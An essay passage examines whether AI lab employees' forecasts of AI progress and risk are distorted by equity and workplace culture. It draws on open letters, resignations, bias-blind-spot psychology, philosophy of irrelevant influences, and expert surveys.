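A lab could easily test this by asking everyone who receives a job offer for a forecast before they reply, then asking again a year later, including those who turned the offer down. If the two groups' forecasts already differed before they replied and then changed in the same way, selection would explain most of the gap. If only the forecasts of those who joined changed, something about the job would be the cause, though that could be inside information rather than bias.

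A forecast someone made before joining a lab can still be wrong, but outsiders can check it more easily. Legg based his on public information, so anyone can examine his reasoning without first deciding whether to trust DeepMind.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the industry. Defenders can reasonably argue that employees whose shares determined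 their opinions would be unlikely to ask for ways to slow their own industry.

The request was mild, which is part of the answer. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought they had played down the danger by writing that a good future was "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi, a widely read AI commentator, defended the wording as about the strongest that so many people would sign. He is probably right, but a letter worded so that people with very different beliefs can all sign it is weak evidence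 of what any one of them believes.

Signing may also have carried little risk, because employees who signed were publicly agreeing with the people who decide their pay. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the effort. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

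A coordinated slowdown could raise or lower the value of her shares. If every lab had to slow down at once, each could spend less on competing without falling behind, and the leaders might find it easier to stay ahead. But a slowdown that delayed new products for years would hurt the shares.

About a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the evening of its launch, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind together. Zvi takes these shares from a count by Andrew Trask that uses LinkedIn for the number of employees. Anthropic may have attracted more people who worry about AI, or its staff may have found it easier to sign after their chief executive and several co-founders had. We can't tell which from the signatures, and a low share after one day doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed.

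Some details suggest more independence than the endorsements do. akrolsmir's copy of the launch list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. They may have feared their employers' reaction or wanted to avoid publicity, but they can't have signed to impress colleagues. A few named employees went well beyond the official position. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was quite afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

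Others signed with reservations. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if governments mishandled it. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. If labs pressed a single view of strategy on their staff, we would expect less disagreement than this. But only 70 of the signatories left comments, and people with unusual views had more reason to explain themselves.

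The letter is much weaker evidence about timelines than about strategy. Its first factual claim is that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If investors believed that too, those companies would be worth more, so a signatory who accepted the claim was not speaking against her financial interest.

### Giving up equity

Kokotajlo took a much larger financial risk. He quit OpenAI in April 2024 after, as Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He then refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, although under the exit terms refusing put his vested equity at risk. TIME valued that equity at about $2 million. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that he had given up at least 85% of his family's wealth. If both figures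 are right, the family would have kept at most about $350,000.

He explained that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. He may have lost nothing, because OpenAI backed down once the exit terms became public. But the strength of his decision as evidence depends on what he expected when he made it. Even if he saw only a 50% chance of losing the shares, he was accepting an average loss of about $1 million to speak freely.

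Refusing also improved his standing in the community where he was likely to work next. In the same discussion, simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work should reward him with money or recognition, and another participant argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably not lead an AI safety organisation. His social incentive to refuse therefore conflicted with his financial incentive to sign. The choice was still hardly self-serving, since he couldn't count on that community to replace $2 million.

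Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and about three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. He accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He told Axios that he gave up all his equity by leaving two months before it would have started to vest (*Scoop*, 2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation.

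He could have waited two months and made the same criticisms after receiving his first shares. His decision not to wait suggests that he thought the matter was urgent, or that he knew people would take him more seriously if he left with nothing from Anthropic. He did keep equity in OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but that probably doesn't explain his warning, because he criticised OpenAI too, and a slowdown across the industry could reduce the value of those shares.

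Coxon's testimony partly supports each side. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Critics describe this kind of distortion, and it encourages the race that partly led Coxon to leave.

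Kokotajlo and Coxon both still expected fast progress after giving up their shares. Kokotajlo went on to publish scenarios about it, and Coxon wrote when he resigned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the prospect of wealth sustained such beliefs, we would expect people to doubt them more after giving up the money. Two cases can't establish much, and a belief picked up from colleagues could easily outlast the job. Still, both men rejected their employer's strategy and kept something close to its timelines, which is what we would expect if views on timelines depend less on loyalty to a company than views on strategy do.

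One objection is that people who leave are not typical of people who stay. Employees whose judgment resists money and social pressure are more likely to resign if they come to distrust the company, and each such resignation raises the proportion of remaining employees whose judgment doesn't resist those influences. Kokotajlo and Coxon show that a lab employee can reach a conclusion against their own interests and act on it, but their cases don't show how many of their former colleagues could do the same.

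Defenders may reply that most employees hardly think about their shares. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he worried about his locked-up equity, which was a huge proportion of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. If he is right, that is evidence against deliberate calculation, but people can engage in motivated reasoning without thinking about share prices.

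Some employees who stay share the fears of those who leave. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. If the summary is accurate, one of Anthropic's most senior safety researchers was able to make this admission two months before the company's shares went on sale, though investors would have found it very unwelcome. He and Coxon seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about whether to keep working at Anthropic, and equity gives employees a reason to stay.

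## The case against explaining disagreement by bias

According to a third position, the causes of an employee's beliefs matter much less than either critics or defenders of the labs think. Showing that an engineer expects rapid AI progress because of her shares in the lab does not show that progress will be slow, and she can usually find a motive for her critic as well.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

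In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes from Lewis's *God in the Dock*, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he never needs to refute an argument if he can explain why someone makes it. But his father's claim is a theorem, so it would be true even if he believed it out of vanity.

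Lewis argued that people should prove an opponent wrong before asking what led him astray (reproduced in Futility Closet, 2023). He imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Studying the man's wishes cannot show whether this belief is wishful thinking. Someone has to redo the sum, and the man's wishes help explain his answer only if it turns out to be wrong.

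Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a belief is true or false from facts about its origin that have no bearing on whether it is true. Two examples are "She expects AI to automate research by 2030 because she owns shares, so it won't" and "He expected it to before he owned any shares, so it will."

Asking how far to trust someone's word is legitimate. If an engineer says that an unreleased model passed a difficult test, her word is our only evidence, and its value depends on how likely she would be to say this if it weren't true. Her shares in the company could affect that likelihood. If the company then releases the model and the test, anyone can check the result, and her shares are no longer relevant.

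Most arguments about AI timelines fall between these cases. A forecast depends on judgments about which trends will continue, and an employee who argues for short timelines chooses which trends to mention. Her figures may all be correct even if she omits those that would weaken her case. Her motive gives a listener reason to look for omissions, but he still has to find them.

Learning that a speaker is biased also doesn't make her claim less likely than it was before she spoke. A listener might think there is a 20% chance that AI research will be automated, then raise his estimate when a lab employee predicts it. If he learns that she would have predicted it whatever the evidence, he should return to 20%. He should go below 20% only if employees are more likely to make the prediction when it is false, and critics rarely claim that.

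Lewis also thought that people who argue this way exempt themselves. A reader of *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017) quotes his remark that Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes for his beliefs and no reasons, while we have reasons and no causes. Psychologists have since tested whether people apply this double standard.

### Why people who disagree look biased

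In the 1990s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term "naive realism" for people's conviction that they see the world as it is. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) explains how this conviction leads people to see bias in others. If I see things as they are, other reasonable people with the same information should agree with me. When they don't, I look for the cause in them, and I can usually find some self-interest or pressure from their friends.

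Lab employees and their critics can each put the other side's disagreement down to bias. An employee might show a professor a chart of rapidly improving test scores, fail to convince him, and decide that he is defending the field he has spent his life in. The professor, who has explained to her why such scores mislead, might decide that her shares in the lab are biasing her. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible* reports Ross's view that people overrate dialogue because they expect their opponents to agree once they have heard how things really are, and that they blame bias when the opponents still disagree.

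People also use different evidence to judge themselves and others. An employee who wonders whether her shares have influenced her views will examine her own thoughts, find arguments and test results, and probably conclude that the shares had no effect. But motivated reasoning mostly happens outside awareness, so she would find the same thoughts even if the shares had influenced her. Pronin and colleagues call this misplaced trust in one's own introspection the introspection illusion. Her critics can't see her thoughts, so they judge her by her circumstances, which include a large amount of equity.

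In 2002, Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, reported three studies of the difference between how biased people think they are and how biased they think others are. They first gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 and their own at 5.31. These students may have thought that Stanford students reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated their classmates at 5.85 and themselves at 5.05, a smaller gap.

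The students thought, however, that they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task would take. These failings are easy to notice in oneself, at least afterwards. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport claimed to be less susceptible than others to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but about equally susceptible to those that are easy to notice. Vanity may explain some of this, because the biases that were hard to notice also tended to be more embarrassing.

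Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. In the second study, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70% to 80% of people do this. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that objective measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest. It is unlikely that so many were better than average, though some no doubt were.

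The third study comes closest to a dispute between people with opposite interests. Pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence", and the researchers randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did, with average ratings of 4.53 and 2.13 out of 7. Each student then saw both scores and both opinions. Students in these 15 pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57).

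Almost all of that gap came from the high scorers, who saw far more bias in a partner who dismissed the test after failing it than in their own approval of it. A second question, about a "self-protective" tendency, produced no reliable difference. So the third study is weaker evidence of a blind spot than the surveys are. But because the scores were random, the researchers could show that the students' interests had influenced their opinions. Nobody has run a similar experiment by randomly assigning AI researchers to labs or universities.

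These samples were small, and most participants were Stanford students. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the surveys and the second study with larger groups in 2021, including one of 621 American adults. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The main effect held up, with people again rating themselves about one standard deviation less biased than others. But they also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, which the Stanford students had not done. That gap was about a third as large, so people seem to have a blind spot specific to bias, on top of a general tendency to flatter themselves.

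The effect also appears in personal quarrels. *I AM Being Fair* reports three studies in which people thought their own account of a conflict was fair and those who disagreed were biased. In one study, the researchers explained how liking one party could influence a person's judgment and asked participants to correct for it, but the participants failed to do so.

### Disagreement as evidence of bias

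A critic who says he calls lab employees biased because of their shares, not their opinions, may still be influenced by his disagreement with them. *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (Kennedy and Pronin, 2008) tested whether disagreement alone makes people see bias, in experiments described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*. Participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action, which the researchers made more moderate for some readers and more extreme for others. The more a participant disagreed with her, the more biased she seemed to them. Whether her position was more moderate or more extreme made no significant difference.

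Inferring bias from disagreement can be reasonable when we know who is wrong. Suppose that half the people who make forecasts about AI are biased, and that biased forecasters are wrong 60% of the time and unbiased ones 20%. If we know a forecaster is wrong, there is a 75% chance that they are biased. But in most disputes about AI timelines, nobody yet knows who is wrong. If an employee and a professor each assume the other is wrong, each can use this calculation to conclude that the other is probably biased, without learning anything about the pace of progress.

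Kennedy and Pronin also asked participants how they would deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Some had read a profile describing him as prone to bias, and others had read that he was objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperation, such as listening carefully to his points, but those who thought he was biased were more willing to attack his credibility. In another experiment, participants thought an opponent who used aggressive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated. Kennedy and Pronin call the result a spiral, because each side's suspicion leads it to act in ways that confirm the other side's suspicion.

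Lab employees who expect to be accused of defending their shares may stop explaining their evidence to outsiders, who need that explanation to judge the evidence. This is a practical reason to be slow to accuse them of bias.

Pronin and colleagues' 2004 article reviews several studies suggesting that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In one by Miller and Ratner, participants overestimated how much payment would influence potential blood donors and how much smokers and non-smokers disagreed about smoking restrictions. Heath found that workers believed their colleagues cared mainly about pay, but that they themselves cared about things like learning new skills. An outsider who knows little about a lab engineer except the size of her financial stake could easily make the same mistake.

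But cynicism about other people is sometimes correct. Epley and Dunning asked students how many flowers they and others would buy to support a campus charity. The students expected self-interest to have a large effect on others and little effect on themselves, and only their predictions about others were roughly right. If lab employees resemble these students, critics may judge how money affects the employees better than the employees do, but may be no better at judging themselves.

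### When a cause should lower confidence

Suppose an employee learns that she would probably have different beliefs if she had taken another job. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks whether discoveries like this should trouble us. People often say things like "you just believe that because you are a liberal" as a criticism, but philosophers disagree about when such remarks should trouble the believer.

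Their principles are easier to compare if we apply them all to one person. Nadia is an imaginary engineer who is 90% confident that AI will do most AI research by 2032. Three years ago she had offers from a lab and a university, and she chose the lab because it was closer to her parents. She thinks that if she had chosen the university, she would now put the chance at 30%.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed something similar about himself. As a student at Oxford, he came to believe in a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. People of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he suspected he would have rejected it too if he had gone there. His worry suggests that you should not be confident in a belief if another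 setting would have convinced you of the opposite and you have no reason to think yours was a better place to find the truth.

Nadia has a partial answer about timelines, because she has seen unreleased models that her university counterpart has not, whereas philosophers at Oxford and Harvard could read the same arguments. She should still ask whether those models are impressive enough to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. If she also believes that her company is the most careful lab, that belief is harder to defend. If chance had instead taken her to a rival, she might have thought the same of the rival, so on this question she is in much the same position as Cohen.

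In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) points out that the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. He believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, which is usually a boy's name. Likewise, "You only believe that because you work at a lab" may describe Nadia's evidence, if working there let her watch a model complete a week of research without help. It is a serious criticism only if it refers to something that gives her no evidence, such as her wish for her shares to rise. White doubts that the origin of a belief raises a special problem beyond the ordinary ones, such as poor evidence or disagreement with people who are as well placed to know.

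Some philosophers think that Nadia should lower her confidence only to the extent that she has reason to think she broke her own standards of reasoning. For example, she could ask whether she looked harder for flaws in a disappointing test result than in the encouraging ones. If she treated them alike, then on this view she can keep her 90% confidence. This gives her something definite to check, but she may not remember how she treated the results, and experiments on the bias blind spot suggest that she would judge herself too kindly. Her standards may also have changed at the lab. If everyone there accepts a certain kind of chart as strong evidence, she can follow that shared standard and still reach the wrong conclusion.

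Vavova proposes that we revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the reasoning now under suspicion. That Nadia would have said 30% at a university shows that at least one of the two settings leads people to a wrong estimate, but it doesn't show that hers does. She would have an independent reason if what lab employees forecast in the past had usually happened later than they predicted, or if people in other professions tended to overrate whatever they owned shares in.

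Much depends on which of her beliefs Nadia has to set aside. If she may use only what she knew before she joined, she loses three years of real evidence along with any bias. If she sets aside everything she believes about AI, she cannot tell whether the lab or the university is the better place to learn about it. If she sets aside nothing, she can cite her own forecast as proof that the lab taught her well.

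David Christensen and Adam Elga have asked how far we should trust someone who disagrees with us. Christensen argues that we shouldn't base this judgment on the reasoning that led us to our side of the disagreement. On his view, Nadia can't treat a professor's rejection of her forecast as evidence that he is unreliable. She can use other facts about him, such as how his earlier forecasts turned out or how often he works with current models. He can likewise consider her shares, because they are a fact about her that doesn't depend on who is right about 2032.

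In Elga's version, she should set her confidence by estimating, before she hears the professor's view, how likely she is to be right if they disagree. Suppose her estimate is 60%, because she has newer evidence but he has a better record. If she then learns that he thinks AI will not do most AI research by 2032, her confidence that it will should drop from 90% to 60%. She can't get back to 90% by going over her arguments again and noticing that he has failed to appreciate them.

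When two friends who are equally good at arithmetic get slightly different answers for their shares of a restaurant bill, each should think the other is as likely to be right. But a friend who claims that one person's share is larger than the whole bill has probably made a mistake, so an opinion can be absurd enough to count against the person who holds it. The danger is that each side of the AI dispute thinks the other's forecast is absurd in this way.

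Elga also saw that disputes over politics or morality are messier. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, and if they set all of those aside, they may have little left to judge each other by. The same may be true of Nadia and the professor, who probably disagree about whether test scores predict useful work, whether a lack of computing power will slow progress, and how much weight to give a failed forecast from 2019. If she sets all of these aside, she may have no answer to Elga's question, but if she uses them all, she will almost certainly decide that he is the worse judge, and he will decide the same about her.

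Someone who discovers this kind of influence on their forecast doesn't always need to change the forecast. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is a good reason to worry but not a good enough reason to give up the belief. Yarandi argues that learning about the influence can still give the person a practical reason to act. Nadia might keep her forecast for now but ask a sceptic to go through the test results with her, or write down what she would expect to see by next year if she were wrong.

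### The same charge against everyone else

People outside the labs also have something at stake. A professor who has said for twenty years that today's methods will never produce general intelligence would be embarrassed if they did, and his students and grants may depend on a rival approach. The staff of a non-profit that works to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it harder to raise money if donors stopped expecting one soon. A well-known sceptic may owe his audience to his scepticism. All these people have colleagues and friends who would be surprised if they changed their minds.

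When Gao listed how labs distort safety research, one reader cited "Sinclair's Law", after Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The remark applies to anyone with a salary, including the staff of organisations that criticise labs.

Everyone has a motive, but some motives are stronger than others. A tenured professor who adopts shorter timelines will keep his job and his pay, whereas an Anthropic employee with an average holding would lose more than $20 million if the company's share price halved. Outsiders also want different things to be true. An academic with a rival theory has a reason to expect slow progress and a safety organisation has a reason to expect fast progress, so some of their errors may cancel out when we average their forecasts. Employees of the same lab all gain when its shares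 rise, so averaging their opinions wouldn't remove any bias that comes from equity.

The symmetry argument therefore shows that critics can't conclude they are right just because lab employees have a motive for their views. Lab employees could still be more biased than other people, but a critic who claims this has to compare them with someone, and can't assume that outsiders are neutral.

One of Gao's readers feared that comparing the two sides would lead to a battle of "dueling priors", in which each accuses the other of distortion and both reach the conclusions they started with. The reader still guessed that distortion is worse inside the labs. The reader thought that people with the right skills, plenty of time and no earlier commitments would probably agree after a careful investigation, but that such an investigation would be very hard to carry out. One difficulty is that people usually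 learn the skills by working in the field, where they also form opinions and ties to colleagues.

Another reply warned that Gao's advice to spend time in both settings and correct for each can lead people to assume that the truth lies in the middle. Its writer had noticed this habit most often in prominent people at Anthropic. People can easily see themselves as moderate if they don't define the extremes in advance, or if they compare themselves only with the people they happen to meet. If an employee's friends put the chance of an AI catastrophe at either 1% or 50%, an estimate of 25% will seem balanced to her. If they had said 1% or 10%, the same estimate would have seemed extreme, even though the risk itself would be the same.

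Gao replied that he was not recommending the middle in general. He wouldn't advise anyone to split their time between the far left and the far right, and he thinks the communities that worry about AI are much closer to the truth than the labs are. This makes his advice more sensible, but people have to decide which setting is more distorted before they know how far to correct for each. An employee who thinks her lab is the less distorted one could follow the same advice and barely change her views.

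The accusation can also become impossible to disprove. Gao wished that more people were aware of the distortion at labs, and a reader answered that their unawareness was what one would expect if the distortion existed. But people would also be unaware of a distortion that didn't exist. Their unawareness is about equally likely either way, so it is almost no evidence for or against the distortion.

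### Hype and playing down danger

Critics accuse lab employees both of exaggerating what AI can do and of playing down its dangers. Brundage wanted independence from OpenAI partly to avoid being accused of exaggeration. Nate Soares accused the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of playing down the dangers.

Both charges can be true of one person if they concern different beliefs. An employee might overestimate how soon AI will automate research and underestimate how likely it is to escape human control. Her financial interest could explain both errors, because her shares are worth most if investors believe the technology will be powerful and governments believe the company can control it. The charges can also be true of different people at the same lab, such as a sales manager who promises too much and a safety researcher who has become too relaxed about risk. Or they may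 concern what one person tells different audiences, which may reveal little about what she believes.

Gao says that the typical lab employee underpredicts the progress of AI capabilities, while the popular complaint is that lab employees overpredict it. If both claims are about the same employees and the same forecasts, at least one is wrong, and nobody can find out which by studying the employees' motives. Someone has to check the forecasts against what happened, as with Lewis's bank balance.

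Warnings of catastrophe are harder to classify. Some critics regard them as advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful. But aircraft manufacturers don't attract customers by talking about crashes, and a warning that leads to strict regulation could cost a lab a lot of money. The critics can answer that the warnings mostly concern future models, so they make a lab's prospects sound impressive without putting anyone off its current product. That reasonably explains why an executive might welcome the warnings, but it fits Jacob Coxon less well, since he gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned and issued his own warning.

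The explanation by bias is weakest when it fits whatever an employee does. A critic might say that an employee who warns of danger is advertising, one who is reassuring is protecting the company from regulators, and one who keeps quiet is afraid for her shares. If he would call her biased in all three cases, then what she does gives him no evidence of bias. He could make the claim testable by predicting specific errors, for example that employees will give dates for automated AI research that turn out to be too early, and that those with more equity will give earlier dates than colleagues who do the same work.

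## Whether lab employees hold different views

How much lab employees appear to disagree with outsiders depends heavily on whom researchers ask, though critics and defenders of the labs both assume the disagreement exists and argue about its cause. Interviews with 25 AI researchers in 2025 found a divide between frontier labs and universities, but surveys of hundreds of experts found that people in the AI industry made forecasts similar to those of economists and computer scientists.

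### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace until the process no longer needs people. Seven of the researchers worked at a frontier company, defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

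The lab researchers and the academics differed most clearly over the route to automated AI research. Most of the lab researchers thought steady improvement of today's methods would be enough. The academics gave more varied answers, and several saw large obstacles that only new ideas could remove. The academics were also more sceptical that progress would become explosive. The four former lab employees had mixed views. People may become less confident after they leave a lab, or doubters may be more likely to leave, but four people are too few to tell.

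The two groups still agreed on a lot. Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics did. Some people held the view more typical of the other group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one lab scientist expected gradual change and rejected the idea that somebody will one day simply get self-improvement working.

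The core questions did not ask for dates, so we can't tell from the study how many years apart the two groups' timelines are. One lab researcher did offer a rough timetable, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. They assumed that this length doubles about every four months and that AI would need perhaps five more doublings to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. That would take twenty months, which points to spring 2027. METR's measurements are public, so anyone outside the lab could have made the same calculation.

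Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed to take part. They found ten participants through recommendations and their own contacts, eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and seven through published work on automated research or intelligence explosions. An employee who never thinks about AGI was unlikely to be included. The study may therefore describe the lab staff who care about AGI, who Leo Gao guessed are a minority at OpenAI.

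The groups are also so small that chance could produce a striking split. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path to automated research. If affiliation made no difference, at least six of the ten people who saw a clear path would still be lab researchers about 12% of the time.

The groups differed in more than affiliation. All the lab participants were research scientists, but five of the nine academics were PhD students. Geography may matter too. A professor from China said that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. Participants with a European perspective, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism. Some of the apparent divide between labs and universities may therefore be between Silicon Valley and everywhere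 else. To separate the effects of employer and location, researchers could compare lab employees with professors at Stanford and Berkeley, or an American lab's staff in London with its staff in San Francisco.

Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have classified an answer differently. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, read each transcript and classify the participant's position. The paper presents its results as descriptive and does not generalize them to all AI researchers.

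### How each side explains the other

People at the labs mostly attribute their views to experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside remember what the models were like two and four years ago, and the objections from each period that turned out to be false. Such memories are good evidence, but most are of models that outsiders could also use.

All the lab participants said that colleagues regularly discuss AI improving itself, and that the company encourages these conversations. One, the scientist who expected change to be gradual, had been impressed that leaders raised their worries openly and without prompting. A lab whose leaders talk about an intelligence explosion can evidently employ people who doubt it. Another lab researcher said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI take part in the discussions.

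Some academics criticized their own community. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. A lab researcher, rather than an academic, said that academics feel they can't talk about these things without losing funding.

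Academics also have a good reason to be sceptical, because AI researchers have spent decades making promises they failed to keep. Someone who has seen several waves of enthusiasm pass should demand more evidence before believing in the next one. But in a culture that rewards criticism, a professor would benefit from doubting a forecast even if it were sound. This is the same kind of social influence that critics describe at the labs, but it pushes in the opposite direction.

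Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity, and the academics were still more sceptical than the lab researchers. At least some of the academics' doubt is therefore probably sincere, rather than something they express only in public for fear of ridicule.

The more sceptical participants said that labs answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. One lab researcher thought that academics were less informed than many politicians and members of the public. Lab employees also said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, which is the selection effect that defenders describe.

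Participants generally said that their colleagues shared their views. If they are right, the divide extends beyond these 25 people, but this evidence is second-hand. If doubters at a lab or believers at a university tend to keep quiet, their colleagues will overestimate how much everyone agrees.

### What larger surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its early waves in 2025 included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute compared each pair of groups on questions where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

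At the threshold the institute used, chance alone would produce about 20 such results. The institute concluded that the professions don't differ systematically and that its data don't support the common belief that AI company staff are more optimistic than economists. Thirty-two is somewhat more than 20, so a few of the differences may be real, but the excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered many of the questions. Only half of the comparisons involved the industry group.

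*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals between October 2025 and February 2026. It also surveyed members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants considered three scenarios for AI's capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days.

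LEAP asked about the same scenarios in February 2026. The table shows the median chance each group gave the rapid scenario, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (7–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| AI industry and policy staff | 15% (5–20%) | 23% (12–30%) |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 15% (10–25%) |
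| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) |
| General public | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

The AI industry and policy staff gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher chance than the economists did, by five percentage points in one survey and three in the other. The economists in LEAP put it ten points higher than the economists in the other survey did, a larger gap than the one between economists and AI staff in either survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that the samples or the timing could explain the difference between the surveys, since LEAP asked its questions near the end of their own survey period. In their survey, the general public gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the AI staff did.

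The median economist and the median member of the AI industry and policy staff were only about ten percentage points apart on the chance of the slow scenario. People in the same group disagreed far more. A quarter of the AI industry and policy staff put the chance at 16.5% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

The groups differed most on economic growth. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year around 2050, compared with 5.3% for the AI industry and policy staff. But expecting faster growth is not clearly an insider's view. In LEAP, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5% a year around 2030 in the rapid scenario, compared with 4% for the industry and policy staff and 3% for the economists. More than half of the computer scientists in LEAP's early waves were professors.

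These figures are a poor guide to lab employees' views, because Karger and colleagues combine the 27 industry professionals with the 25 policy specialists in most of their analyses. If the industry professionals had given the rapid scenario a much higher chance than the policy specialists did, the combined median would not show the difference.

### The dispute over the scenario question

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, objects that even the slowest of the three scenarios describes very large advances. Someone who expects AI to stagnate until 2031 would have to choose a scenario in which household robots load dishwashers. The post argues that this could shift people's answers towards faster progress by making large advances look like the minimum.

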